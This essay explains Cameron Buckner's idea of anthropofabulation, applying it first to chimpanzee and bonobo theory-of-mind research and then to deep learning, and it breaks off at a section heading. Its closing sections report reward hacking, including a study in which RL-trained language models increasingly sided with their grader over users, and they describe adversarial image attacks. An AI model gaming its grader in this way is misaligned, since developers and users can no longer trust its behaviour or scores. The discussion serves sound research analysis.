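# Anthropofabulation: Cameron Buckner on inflating human abilities when judging other minds

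## The dispute over ape minds and the two errors behind the term

Anthropofabulation is a bias in judging whether an animal or a machine has a given mental ability. A person with this bias uses human performance as the standard and exaggerates how good it is, so the animal fails a test that most people would fail too. The philosopher Cameron Buckner formed the word from "anthropocentrism" and "confabulation" in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013). In psychology, to confabulate is to give a sincere but false account of one's own memories, reasons or abilities. Buckner first used the idea to discuss apes and later applied it to machines.

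Buckner started from a research programme that seemed to be getting nowhere. In 1978 the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", meaning the ability to represent what others see, know, want or believe. The controversy deepened over three decades of experiments. Buckner noticed that the two camps agreed about much of what the chimpanzees had done. The animals had some success when they competed with others, and mostly failed when the task called for cooperation. The camps disagreed about whether this behaviour amounts to a theory of mind. More experiments alone could not settle this, because the camps had never agreed on what the phrase meant.

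### Morgan's Canon

Comparative psychologists, who study minds across species, have usually worried about the opposite bias, anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to a non-human on insufficient or superficial evidence. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argued that most researchers and the public feel comfortable granting chimpanzees a theory of mind by default because people automatically take certain behaviour as a sign that another creature understands minds.

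C. Lloyd Morgan, a founder of the field, proposed a remedy that psychologists now call Morgan's Canon. Under this rule, researchers should not explain an action by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. In practice, this means running controls and designing tasks that animals could not solve through reflexes, innate triggers or simple conditioning.

Readers of the Canon disagree about its strength. Many psychologists take it to mean that the lower explanation should be preferred until someone rules it out. Curry, in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, thinks people have often misread it as a blanket condemnation of mentalistic explanations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a more targeted use, for cases where researchers have good evidence that the species has the simple capacity. Buckner adopts a weak version, on which researchers should stay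 agnostic if a higher and a lower process would both explain a result.

On any of these readings, the Canon is about how to interpret a result. It doesn't help researchers decide beforehand what an animal would have to do to count as having the ability.

### Two readings of the same chimpanzees

The early results looked bad for the apes. Buckner's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) describes experiments from 1996 in which Daniel Povinelli and a colleague let chimpanzees choose which of two people to beg from, only one of whom could see the food. The chimpanzees avoided people whose backs were turned but begged from people with opaque buckets over their heads. Children between two and five passed the same tasks.

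In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues put a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee on opposite sides of an enclosure. Some food was in the open, and some was behind a barrier that hid it from the dominant chimpanzee. They released the subordinate slightly early, and it reliably went for the hidden food.

Josep Call and Michael Tomasello built their case on experiments of this competitive kind, many of which they reviewed in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (2008). In one, a chimpanzee could reach for food through a clear tunnel, where a human rival would see its arm, or through an opaque one. It favoured the opaque one, even though it could not see the human either way. In another, the human had her head down and could only listen, and the chimpanzees preferred a silent door to a noisy one from the first trials.

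False belief was another matter. When experimenters moved food behind a dominant's back, subordinates treated the misinformed dominant just as they treated one who had never known where the food was. So Call and Tomasello gave a split answer. On a "broad construal" of theory of mind, chimpanzees have one, since they grasp what others want, see and know. On a narrow definition that requires an understanding of false belief, they might not. (The second half of that answer has since become less secure: in 2016, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, an eye-tracking study reported that apes do anticipate actions based on false beliefs, although similar studies of infants have had trouble replicating.)

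Povinelli and his co-author Derek Penn accepted that the chimpanzees were doing something clever but denied that it was a theory of mind. A subordinate that avoids food in a dominant's line of gaze may be tracking only the line from the dominant's eyes to the food, with no idea that the dominant sees anything. For Penn and Povinelli, a real theory of mind requires explicit reasoning about what a mental state causes, and it has to work "across disparate behavioral contexts", so success in competition alone is not enough.

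Call and Tomasello had a good reply. They argued that a determined sceptic can invent a behavioural rule to fit any single experiment, but needs more and more rules to explain them all. The same approach would also deny understanding to human infants, since many of the ape studies copy infant studies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two philosophers later counted at least nine rules that Penn and Povinelli needed. Still, this reply is about which explanation is simpler, and it leaves open how much an animal must be able to do before the term applies.

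### How reliable does a mind-reader have to be?

Penn and Povinelli tried to be exact. They used "ms" for a state in one animal's head that carries information about another's mental state, and proposed that a state qualifies if it varies with the other animal's mental state "in a generally reliable manner". Buckner objects that this only moves the vagueness, because it doesn't specify how reliable the state must be or in how many kinds of situation. It can't have to be perfectly reliable, because philosophers broadly agree that anything that can represent must also be able to misrepresent.

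More reliability is not always better either. Buckner borrows this point from signal detection theory, which sorts the outcomes of any yes-or-no detector into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. His example is a subordinate that must decide whether a dominant is angry. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the dominant is angry in 10% of encounters, that staying put when it is angry does 1,000 units of harm, and that running away needlessly does 50.

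| Policy | Hits | False alarms | Right overall | Average cost per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumpy cue | 90% | 50% | 54% | 32.50 |
| Strict cue | 60% | 5% | 91.5% | 42.25 |
| Always run | 100% | 100% | 10% | 45.00 |
| Never run | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100.00 |

The jumpy cue is the best of the four policies, even though it is right barely more often than a coin toss. It misses an angry dominant in one of every 100 encounters, for an average loss of 10 units, and gives a false alarm in 45, for an average loss of 22.50 units. The strict cue is right far more often, but it misses an angry dominant in four of every 100 encounters, and the average loss from those misses alone is 40 units.

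If the penalty for a false alarm were 1 unit instead of 50, the jumpy cue would still beat the strict one, with a loss of 10.45 against about 40, but the animal would do better to ignore both and always run, for a loss of 0.90. A crude cue is useful only where false alarms do some harm and misses do much more.

So an animal may often be inaccurate because it is using limited resources sensibly, and a low score does not by itself show that it cannot represent anger. This argument covers only half of the dispute, though, because Penn and Povinelli also care about the range of situations in which an animal can use what it knows, which accuracy scores don't measure.

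### One plus, then two

If perfection isn't required, someone has to choose what level of ability counts. The sceptics chose a human level, which Buckner classes as a kind of anthropocentrism. Povinelli had himself condemned anthropocentrism, but Buckner takes him to have condemned two other forms of it. The methodological form is testing animals on tasks that suit humans, and the evaluative form is finding animals intelligent or interesting only in so far as they behave like us. Buckner instead accuses Povinelli of semantic anthropocentrism, which is sharpening a vague psychological term so that only human-level ability counts. He compares this to deciding how little hair makes a man bald, where people who have just been thinking of Patrick Stewart will set a lower limit than people who have been thinking of Cher.

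To keep the levels apart, Buckner extends Penn and Povinelli's notation:

- ms: a state that tracks another's mental state with some unspecified reliability
- ms+: one that does so as reliably as people typically do
- ms++: one that does so at the highest range of human performance

Semantic anthropocentrism on its own sets the bar at ms+. Buckner allows that there might be a principled defence of this, since some of these terms come from human psychology. People who anthropofabulate also make the second error, exaggerating what humans ordinarily do. They therefore set the bar at ms++ and treat it as obvious that nothing less deserves the name.

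Buckner's main evidence is Povinelli's own statements. Povinelli maintained that the ability he required was "manifestly obvious in human behavior". But he wrote in 2011 that adults approach social situations "in more chimp-like ways than young children", and he conceded in 2012 that people do not rely on the ability "most of the time in regard to our everyday interactions with others". By his own account, he held chimpanzees to a standard that people seldom meet in everyday social life.

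This makes Povinelli a slightly awkward example. He keeps pointing out that people overrate their mind-reading, so he is hardly overrating it without noticing, as Buckner admits in a note. Buckner says Penn and Povinelli failed to examine the definition, so they kept a standard that came from the flattering picture of human thought they had rejected.

A sceptic could also answer that rarely using an ability is different from lacking it, since most adults can do long division but go months without doing any. That seems right, so the concession cannot show that people lack the ability. It does show that the ability explains little of everyday human social life, which is the point Buckner pursues. He proposes judging competing definitions by their scope (how many cases a term covers) and their power (how much it tells us about those cases). The ms++ definition gains power by separating humans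 from apes neatly, but it loses scope because it also leaves out most of what people do. Someone who wants to know what makes humans unique might accept that loss, but there is no reason to accept it when studying the tacit skills behind most human interaction or the conditions under which social understanding evolves.

Buckner adds that the sceptics cannot defend their definition by pointing to the weakness of the ape experiments, because only someone who already accepts that definition would think the experiments too weak to reveal "genuine" theory of mind.

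### Do people overrate their own minds?

Buckner offers a good deal of evidence for the second error. He cites Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling more than we can know* (1977), along with later work on bias and judgement, for the claim that people give careful justifications for things they did on a whim, by rule of thumb or because of the situation they were in. People also remember events that never happened, and they are routinely overconfident.

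He leans as well on what he calls a careful meta-analysis of dozens of studies, and here his description is off. Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007), ran six new studies and pooled them with three more from their own laboratory, for a total of over 1,300 participants and 8,000 explanations. (They do mention a meta-analysis of 173 studies, but it tested an older hypothesis about personality and situation, and found an average effect of about zero.)

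The participants explained why they or someone else had done something. A man who worked 14-hour days might say he did it to make more money, which is a reason. An onlooker might say he is driven to achieve, which is a background cause. Malle and colleagues found that people offered relatively more reasons for their own actions than for other people's, with a standardised difference of 0.69, a fairly large effect in psychology.

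That asymmetry is real, but it does not measure whether people overrate themselves. People may cite their own reasons because they remember them, in which case the explanations may be accurate, or because they want to look rational. Malle and colleagues left the question open. In their sixth study, observers told to make the other person look good gave more reasons than other observers did, while people told to make themselves look good changed their explanations very little. The result fits Buckner's suggestion that we describe "us" as reasoners and "them" as driven by circumstance, though it was Buckner who extended the idea from other people to chimpanzees.

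### Memory and metacognition

The case is stronger for episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own past, because here the evidence bears directly on the ability in dispute. Sceptics about animals have held that episodic memory requires consciously replaying a past experience. Buckner answers that people largely reconstruct their memories and often confabulate them, and that those who confabulate report the same feeling of remembering. He cites a representative survey of the US population by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris (2011) as evidence that people generally overestimate how reliable memory is, an error that causes well-known problems with eyewitness testimony in court.

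The dispute over metacognition, the ability to represent one's own mental states, is more like the theory-of-mind dispute. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued that animals which seem to know when they are unsure may just be responding to the relative strength of their beliefs, without representing those beliefs at all. He granted that the same simple mechanism could explain most of the evidence for metacognition in people. Buckner thinks Carruthers may well be right about the mechanism, but doubts that animals using it therefore lack "genuine" metacognition, since most of the human evidence would fail by that standard too.

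An inflated standard can also lead researchers to credit animals with too much. In another note, Buckner says this happens when anthropomorphism joins the other two errors. A researcher defines an ability by an exaggerated picture of people, then credits a chimpanzee with it on thin evidence, even though people themselves mostly lack it. Buckner calls this the worst outcome and suspects that Penn and Povinelli believed their opponents guilty of it. But the accusation is fair only if the opponents had the inflated definition in mind, and Call and Tomasello had expressly declined to credit chimpanzees with a fully human-like psychology of belief and desire.

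## Hume's Dictum, the rule Buckner proposes against the bias

Morgan's Canon leaves open what counts as having an ability, so Buckner proposes another rule of thumb, which he calls Hume's Dictum. He takes it from *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), in which David Hume was writing against rationalists such as Descartes, who credited people with elaborate powers of reason and regarded animals as machines. Hume held that when we propose an explanation for a mental operation that people and animals share, "we must apply the same hypothesis to both". He thought philosophers usually failed this test because they imagined a refinement of thought beyond the capacity not only of animals but "even of children and the common people in our own species".

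### Which terms, and what counts as fair

An obvious objection is that the rule assumes what is in dispute, since it covers operations that people and animals share, and the two camps disagree about whether apes have theory of mind. Buckner answers by applying the rule to any vague term that could reasonably cover both people and animals. He starts from the descriptions that anyone who understands the term would accept. For theory of mind he suggests four: it lets those who have it predict or explain what others do, humans are especially good at it, autistic people typically have trouble with it, and it works by representing others' mental states. A definition that grossly violates these descriptions is no longer a definition of theory of mind.

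This reply is limited because the fourth description is the one the two camps disputed. Penn and Povinelli denied that an ape following a line of gaze represents any mental state. The list can rule out far-fetched definitions, but it doesn't rule out either camp's.

The fairness requirement applies to the competence criterion, which is what a subject must by definition be able to do to count as having the ability. Unless verbal skill is part of the ability, researchers should prefer measures that work for both humans and animals, such as looking times, to spoken questions. They should give animals a background as close as possible to that of the human subjects. They should also treat people's reports about their own thinking as behaviour that may mislead. Buckner sums this up as "equal skepticism". Memory researchers, for example, have long asked people whether they "remember" an event or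 merely "know" that it happened, and have taken "remember" as a sign that the person consciously replayed it. No animal can answer the question, and a person's answer doesn't establish that any replay took place.

Buckner's main evidence of unfairness is a 2007 review by the primatologist Christophe Boesch, who found problems in nearly every experiment comparing theory of mind in apes and humans. Unlike the humans, the chimpanzees were captive, worked with another species and used unfamiliar materials. They also worked without their parents, while the humans often had parents nearby. Any of these differences could lower an ape's score whether or not it understands minds.

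The begging experiments that Povinelli and Timothy Eddy published in 1996 show how much this might matter. Their chimpanzees failed a range of tasks, but in 2008 Bulloch and colleagues reported that other chimpanzees had passed some of them. Bulloch's team suggested that their chimpanzees, like children, had more experience of working with people. This was speculation, and two groups of chimpanzees can differ in many ways. Still, the later success makes it hard to attribute the earlier failures to a limit of the species.

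The last part of the Dictum sets the standard at the typical performance of children and ordinary adults, which rules out a standard that only the best human performance meets. Apes may still fail, because most people might meet a fair standard that no animal meets. Buckner thinks it is partly an empirical question whether setting the standard at the ordinary human level is a mistake.

### Choosing between definitions

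Several definitions can satisfy the Dictum, and researchers then have to weigh scope (the cases covered) against power (how much the term explains about them). Penn and Povinelli's strict definition would have a lot of power, because they link the reasoning it requires to language, culture and political intrigue. But its scope is narrow. Everything else, including most of everyday human social life, falls under "behaviour-reading", a category Buckner considers so loose that it could explain almost any result after the fact.

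A definition can also be too easy to meet. If any response to another animal's posture counted, the term would cover a huge number of species and explain little about them. Buckner points to a middle option from the psychologist Andrew Whiten, who treats a mental-state representation as an "intervening variable", a hidden state that combines information from situations that look different. Such a state can simplify an explanation. Connecting four cues directly to three responses takes 12 links, but connecting them through a single state takes seven. Call and Tomasello argue that chimpanzees combine cues this way, including eye direction, body orientation and the type of barrier in the line of sight.

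Buckner gives no formula for trading scope against power, and accepts that the right balance depends on what researchers want to explain. Alexandria Boyle (2023), in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, bases a rival approach on that dependence. She describes a dispute about rats that free a trapped cagemate. Sceptics would credit the rats with empathy only if their actions were properly sensitive to the other rat's distress. An optimist can reply that people sometimes hug a distressed person who will feel worse for it, and we still call that empathy. This reply is much like Hume's Dictum, but Boyle doesn't think it settles the dispute, because a sceptic can answer that the hugger isn't acting from empathy either.

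She proposes asking which categories a particular field of science can't do without. Some brown bears on Alaskan islands have polar bear ancestry and can breed with polar bears. A geneticist has reason to class them as polar bears, but an ecologist, who cares about how they live, does not. Similarly, a medical researcher studying disorders of human empathy may need a narrower category than a biologist asking why empathy evolved in different lineages. So the question "do rats have empathy?" has no answer until someone specifies the field.

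If Boyle is right, a strict definition may suit human psychology and fail only when someone applies it to other species, so it need not come from bias. This seems a better explanation than bias for why careful researchers keep disagreeing. But it doesn't justify an exaggerated standard, because a category that ordinary people rarely fit would be of limited use in human psychology too.

### Which children?

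Buckner calls the mention of children the "stickiest question" in applying the Dictum. If researchers compare apes with six-month-old babies, they will almost certainly conclude that apes and humans share theory of mind, because babies that young track mental states so poorly. If they use 20-year-olds instead, they will conclude that it is uniquely human. The same problem arises for memory, because people's answers to the "remember" or "know" question do not become stable until late adolescence.

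Buckner concedes that there is no general answer but suggests, as a heuristic, that researchers look at children too young to have had much learning or cultural support that animals could not also receive. The older the child, the more likely a better score reflects upbringing rather than a special human mechanism. Boesch argued that even the age at which children explicitly understand false beliefs varies widely with culture and development.

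This is Buckner's weakest reply. Some abilities may mature late for reasons that have little to do with teaching, and a sceptic could say that learning from culture is part of what makes human minds different. The heuristic is also imprecise. Two researchers could both follow it and choose different ages, such as three and six, but children begin to pass traditional false-belief tests between those ages, at about four.

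The worry that the Dictum forbids studying exceptional human ability is easier to answer. Researchers can coin a new term for such an ability or add a modifier to an old one, as Buckner does with his plus signs. He compares this to chemistry, where one periodic table covers different isotopes and ions of an element without anyone deciding which form is "genuine".

The Dictum also appears to conflict with Morgan's Canon. If an ape fails a test, researchers following a strong reading of the Canon should conclude that it lacks the higher ability, while those following the Dictum should suspect the test. Buckner proposes using the Dictum to choose a fair criterion, then the Canon to judge whether the results meet it. This works only on the moderate reading of the Canon, and many psychologists use the strong one. Morgan himself would probably have been sympathetic, since he warned in 1930 that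 anyone interpreting animals must learn to see their own mind at levels well below its reflective best.

### False beliefs since 2013

When Buckner's paper appeared, apes had repeatedly failed tests of false belief. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), tried a test designed for infants. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched films while an eye-tracker followed their gaze. In one version, a man saw an ape-like character hide in one of two haystacks. While the man was away, the character switched haystacks and then left. The man came back and walked towards the midpoint between the haystacks. An ape that tracks his belief should look towards the haystack where he last saw the character.

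Of the 40 apes that watched the haystack film, 30 looked at either haystack during the approach, and 20 of those looked first at the one the man had in mind. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. In another film, about a stone hidden in a box, 17 of 22 did the same, a result chance would produce much less often. The combined result for the 29 apes that took part in both was clearer still.

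Krupenye and colleagues admitted that the apes might have used a rule that people search for things where they last saw them. The same rule could explain success in the infant version of the test, so under the Dictum a sceptic who invokes it against apes has to invoke it against infants too.

Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), tried to rule out this alternative. They gave 47 apes experience of one of two new barriers that looked identical from a distance, but up close one was opaque and the other see-through. All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man hid behind such a barrier while the character moved and removed an object. Only apes that knew the barrier as opaque should have expected him to be mistaken. The apes' looking times fitted this prediction (p = 0.033), but their first looks, the main measure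 in 2016, did not differ between the groups (p = 0.46). Part of the experiment also repeated the 2016 study, and the looking-time effect held up among the 11 apes that had not seen the matching condition before. This evidence is encouraging but limited, and repeat experiments in this field are often equivocal themselves, as Boyle (2021) argues in *Replication, Uncertainty and Progress in Comparative Cognition*.

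Evidence also comes from a task in which apes had to act on what they understood, not only from eye movements. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017), Buttelmann and colleagues let apes help a person who was trying to open an empty box. When the person wrongly believed that an object was inside, the apes unlocked the box that really held it in 72% of trials, but they chose at random when the person didn't know where the object was.

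Meanwhile, the evidence from humans has weakened, because several attempts to repeat the original looking test with toddlers, and some with adults, have failed. Kano, Call and Krupenye, in *Primates pass dynamically social anticipatory-looking false belief tests* (2020), argue that the ape results have held up better, perhaps because the films shown to apes contain conflicts that the animals want to follow. They acknowledge that monkeys pass this kind of looking test but fail another, which measures whether they look longer when someone acts against a false belief. A sceptic can fairly call the ape evidence unsettled, but should then say the same about the evidence from toddlers.

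### Pointing for an ignorant partner

These studies did not answer one of the sceptics' better points, that apes mostly fail when a task calls for cooperation. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested it with three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco. A bonobo watched one experimenter hide food under one of three cups. The bonobo's partner, a second experimenter, sat opposite behind a barrier that was either solid or had a window. Once the barrier was gone, the partner waited ten seconds, looked over the cups and wondered aloud where the food was. If the partner then found the food, the bonobo got to eat it.

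Each bonobo had 24 trials with an ignorant partner and 24 with a knowledgeable one. When the partner was ignorant, the bonobos pointed sooner, and the odds of pointing were about 3.4 times as high (95% confidence interval roughly 1.5 to 8.3). In a control test, Nyota pointed more when an ignorant partner was there than when nobody was, so he wasn't just reaching for the food.

Three animals is a very small sample. Michigan Public (2025) quoted Catherine Crockford, who has studied warning calls in wild chimpanzees, as saying that "at least two of three bonobos" showed the effect. The cooperation was also self-interested. According to the 2022 review *When and how do non-human great apes communicate to support cooperation?*, apes in earlier experiments pointed out a hidden tool when a person needed it to get food for them, but did not do so reliably when the person wanted the food for herself.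 So the bonobo result undermines the claim that apes can use what they know about others only in competition, but it doesn't show that they inform others for the others' benefit.

Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, doubt that the bonobos represented ignorance. They imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon who sees a stranger pass the window. The prisoner has no idea what the stranger knows, but may still bang on the window and point to the key. Likewise, a bonobo with no view about its partner's knowledge has good reason to point. An ape would provide better evidence if it expected an ignorant person to look for information, or was surprised when that person found a reward hidden in one of 50 places on the first try. Ordinary adults presumably have such expectations, so this standard is not inflated. Townrow and Krupenye, in *Reply to Royka and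 Santos* (2025), agree that their experiment alone cannot rule out the alternative and endorse the proposed tests.

Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, suspects that simple reward learning explains the bonobos' pointing. Practice trials had taught them that a partner who saw the food would hand it over without any pointing. A partner who hadn't seen it would find it only one time in three without help, so pointing made a reward more likely. Townrow and Krupenye had found no sign of learning during the test, but that doesn't exclude habits from earlier dealings with people. Tauzin also cites his own larger studies, which gave subjects no practice. In those studies, human infants adjusted their pointing to a partner's ignorance or false belief, but apes did not.

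Boesch's complaint applies to that comparison, because the infants were pointing for their own species. But it doesn't address the reward explanation, which the Canon still requires researchers to take seriously. The two demands are hard to meet together, because a fair test needs apes with long experience of human partners, and the more experience they have, the harder it is to find a task whose rewards they haven't already learned.

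## Four criticisms of deep learning, scored against what humans really do

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), Buckner extended the argument from apes to deep neural networks, which are many layers of simple units whose connection strengths come from training on data. By then such networks could label photographs as well as people, and one had beaten a human master at Go. Critics replied that the networks work nothing like a human mind. They need too much data, misread images that would fool no human, can't be understood from outside, and chase rewards instead of solving problems. Buckner argues that people have much the same flaws, and that critics overlook this because they compare the networks with an idealised human.

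Buckner sets aside three other criticisms as open empirical questions: that networks can't combine familiar concepts into new ones as needed (compositionality), can't apply what they have learned to very different tasks, and can't tell causes from correlations. He also leaves out language, because he thinks it needs its own article or book. He doesn't claim to prove that networks are intelligent, or even that they closely resemble human minds. If his rebuttals work, they answer only four of the arguments against a resemblance.

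### The words "real" and "genuine"

Before turning to the four criticisms, Buckner warns against the claim that only systems meeting some strict condition have "real" or "genuine" intelligence. He regards these adjectives as honorifics with no empirical content, which a critic can redefine at will. His example is Bringsjord and colleagues, who denied in 2018 that neural networks do "real" learning. They hold that a person has really learned something only if they can demonstrate it from formal definitions, as a mathematics student does when proving a theorem. This would mean that children don't really learn to walk, talk or recognise objects.

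Buckner also sees practical problems with inflating human abilities. Earlier AI researchers who began with expert knowledge and explicit rules tended to build fragile systems. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would have needed complete reprogramming to play another game. Also, whenever a machine meets the standard, a critic can raise it by interpreting "real" more strictly.

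The warning is useful, but it doesn't refute any particular standard. Someone who says that a network has memorised its answers without "really" learning may mean that it will fail on new examples, which anyone can test, and could make the same claim without the word "really". Without that word, Bringsjord and colleagues are claiming only that the networks of 2018 didn't justify what they had learned with formal proofs, which nobody disputed.

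### Data hunger

Researchers usually trained image-labelling networks on ImageNet, a database of 14 million hand-labelled pictures. Children seem to need far fewer examples, sometimes only one. Lake and colleagues argued in 2015 that people can learn to recognise an unfamiliar handwritten character, and to draw its parts, after seeing it once.

Buckner thinks the common-sense count of the examples humans learn from is too low. He suggests counting a baby's ten minutes with a new toy as tens of thousands of examples, where an onlooker might count one. The baby sees the toy from many angles, and each view can train the visual cortex separately. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming, and can recombine them. Recordings from sleeping rats have shown them mentally exploring maze routes they had never taken.

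Buckner cites studies suggesting that human vision takes in about 10 to 12 images a second. Ten minutes at that rate gives 6,000 to 7,200 views, so the baby would need to replay each one about twice to reach 20,000, which seems a modest requirement. But he also mentions that attention starts shifting to a new stimulus in as little as 20 milliseconds. Counting a view every 20 milliseconds would give 30,000 without any replay. The total depends heavily on what counts as a view, which he concedes is hard to decide.

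Engineers usually run a network through its training images many times, so if the baby's replays count, the network's repeats should count too. Thousands of similar views of one toy may also teach less than thousands of different toys, although a baby's experience is richer than a set of still photographs. *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, an essay on the blog Infinite Faculty, makes the related point that systems trained in many realistic situations learn something fundamentally different from those trained in simplified ones. Counting examples therefore can't settle the comparison.

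The gap in Go is much harder to explain away. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go master Lee Sedol, trained on more than 160,000 recorded games and then played over 100 million against itself. Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. The recorded games come to only about three times Lee's maximum, but self-play raises the ratio to at least 2,000 to one. Counting positions instead of games wouldn't help, because it would raise both totals. Replay during sleep could close the gap only if Lee had gone through more than 9,000 complete games every night for 30 years, or about one every three seconds for eight hours, and nothing Buckner cites suggests that people do this.

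Buckner has a better reply about handwriting. Critics had discounted networks that learned from a single example because the networks needed extensive training beforehand. But adults who learn a new character at a glance have also had years of practice at reading and writing. The rival programs that critics favoured start with knowledge programmers put in by hand, and Buckner doubts that the human genome has room for anything so specific. He says it is unfair to hold this against networks until someone finds out how much practice people need before one example is enough, though by the same reasoning it can't count in their favour either.

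The comparison can also be unfair to humans. The cognitive psychologist Jeffrey Bowers made this point in a comment on a blog post by the philosopher Deborah Mayo, *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026). Bowers had reviewed a dozen or more studies that used the success of language models (networks trained to predict text) to argue that children don't need innate knowledge to learn a language. He faulted all of them for weak testing. The problems he listed included models trained on orders of magnitude more data than a child gets, and models with a short-term memory of hundreds or thousands of words.

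### Adversarial images

Goodfellow and colleagues added noise to a photograph of a panda, too faint for people to see. A network that had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Other researchers produced "rubbish images", which look meaningless to people but which networks label confidently. Engineers found that they could block many of the noise attacks by slightly rotating or smoothing the picture, but rubbish images were harder to counter. Goodfellow and colleagues compared what the networks had learned to a Potemkin village, a convincing front, because it works on ordinary images but fails on improbable ones.

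For the rubbish images, Buckner relies on a 2019 study by Zhou and Firestone, in which people were highly accurate at picking the network's label for each image from a short list. The networks also had to choose from a fixed list, whereas a person can normally answer that a picture looks like nothing in particular. Buckner compares the images to inkblots. An inkblot can look like a duck without anyone thinking it is a picture of one. Children and adult chimpanzees find that distinction hard, and nobody had tried to train the networks to make it.

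Boesch made the same complaint about ape research, that the two groups took different tests, and it seems fair here too. Still, guessing another system's answer from a list is easier than seeing the image the way that system does. A person might guess correctly from a patch of colour or a repeated texture. The study also can't explain the panda image, in which people see no change.

On invisible noise, Buckner cites Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who trained networks only on adversarial images and found that the networks could then classify ordinary photographs well. When the researchers instead removed the features that made networks vulnerable, performance on ordinary photographs fell significantly. So the networks seem to be using patterns that help predict what is in a picture but that people can't detect or don't use. Buckner suggests that the networks' answers may not be mistakes, and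 that we shouldn't fault them for this sensitivity any more than we fault Einstein for seeing things in equations that others had missed.

But this defends the networks' intelligence by accepting that they are somewhat less like us. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, then the critics' original claim that the networks don't see as people do is true, and the dispute is over whether that is a fault. Buckner also accepts that the security problem remains, because a sticker on a stop sign could make a driverless car read it as a speed limit.

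### Opaque decisions

The third criticism is that networks are black boxes, with so many layers and parameters that nobody can say why they reached a decision. Buckner thinks this complaint confuses the question of what caused the decision with the question of whether it was a good one. He cites several experiments suggesting that people often don't answer both questions when they give their reasons, though we tend to assume they do.

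Some experiments involve split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres have lost their connection, often through surgery to reduce seizures. An experimenter can show only the right hemisphere an instruction to get up and walk. The patient gets up. The left hemisphere, which handles most language, never received the instruction, but when the experimenter asks why the patient got up, the patient gives a plausible reason, such as wanting a Coke from the kitchen.

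People with intact brains do something similar in experiments on choice blindness. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between options, distracted them, and then gave them an option they had not chosen. Most people readily justified the choice they hadn't made, often without noticing the switch.

People may even prefer invented reasons. Ehsan and colleagues (2018) recorded the reasons people gave for their moves in the video game *Frogger*, then trained a system to attach similar reasons to a network's moves. They compared this system with a robot that only announced its moves and another that reported its confidence in numbers, probably the most accurate of the three. People liked the humanlike reasons best, and according to Buckner, the more causally accurate an explanation was, the less they liked it.

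These experiments show that people can give false reasons without knowing it. But the experiments depend on brain damage or a trick, so we can't tell from them how often this happens in daily life. Someone who puts on a coat and says he did so because he was cold is presumably often right.

Buckner's neatest evidence comes from applying the same kind of procedure to a network and a brain. Researchers at Google used software to find which images most strongly activate parts of a network, and it produced odd hybrids such as "pig-snails" and "camel-birds", which made the network seem alien. When other researchers applied this kind of method to neurons in a live monkey, the images were just as strange. In one respect the network is less opaque than the brain, since researchers can record every unit in it and rerun a decision with a single change, which they can't do with a brain.

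Buckner makes a large concession when he grants that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people. A hospital choosing diagnostic software gains little from learning that doctors confabulate too. It needs to know when the software will fail, and it already has other checks on doctors, including exams, colleagues and the courts. Buckner's rebuttal addresses the claim that opacity makes networks unlike us, but an engineer who wants a system people can inspect has no reason to lower the standard.

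### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from a signal that scores its actions. Sometimes it learns to score well without doing what the designers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In the best-known example, OpenAI researchers trained a network on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The boat turned in tight circles, collecting bonuses that kept reappearing, and never finished the race. In another case, a simulated cheetah rewarded for moving forward learned to fall over and flop along on its back.

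Buckner answers that people are also notorious for exploiting rewards in unintended ways. Players of *Fallout 4* found that building and dismantling copper statues of a baseball player earned a few experience points each time, and some did it for twelve hours straight. Designers patch the game when this happens, and nobody concludes that the players misunderstood it. Outside games, people chase credit scores, social media likes and university rankings at the expense of whatever those numbers were meant to track. Buckner proposes improving the environments in which people and machines learn. For machines, he suggests richer rewards, including signals that work like fatigue, injury or embarrassment.

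The parallel leaves out a difference. The *Fallout* players know what the game is for and could go back to the story if asked. The *CoastRunners* network had only its score to learn from, and nothing in its training indicated that the point was to win a race. So the players were ignoring a purpose they understood, whereas the network probably never represented one. We can't distinguish these two cases just by watching a boat go round in circles.

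A more recent experiment can separate the two possibilities in language models. Suppose a model comes to believe that its grader prefers one style of computer code, and switches to it. The model may be after the reward, or it may assume that users want the same style. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents in which the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want another. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader.

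This is closer to human behaviour than the boat was, because a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader resembles a student who writes what the examiner wants to read. The result supports Buckner's view that the training environment deserves much of the blame. But his recommendation to improve the environment "rather than" fault the learner now looks too simple. Training can leave a model with a general tendency to please its grader, which may persist after someone fixes the original reward.

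### Shared faults and shared processes

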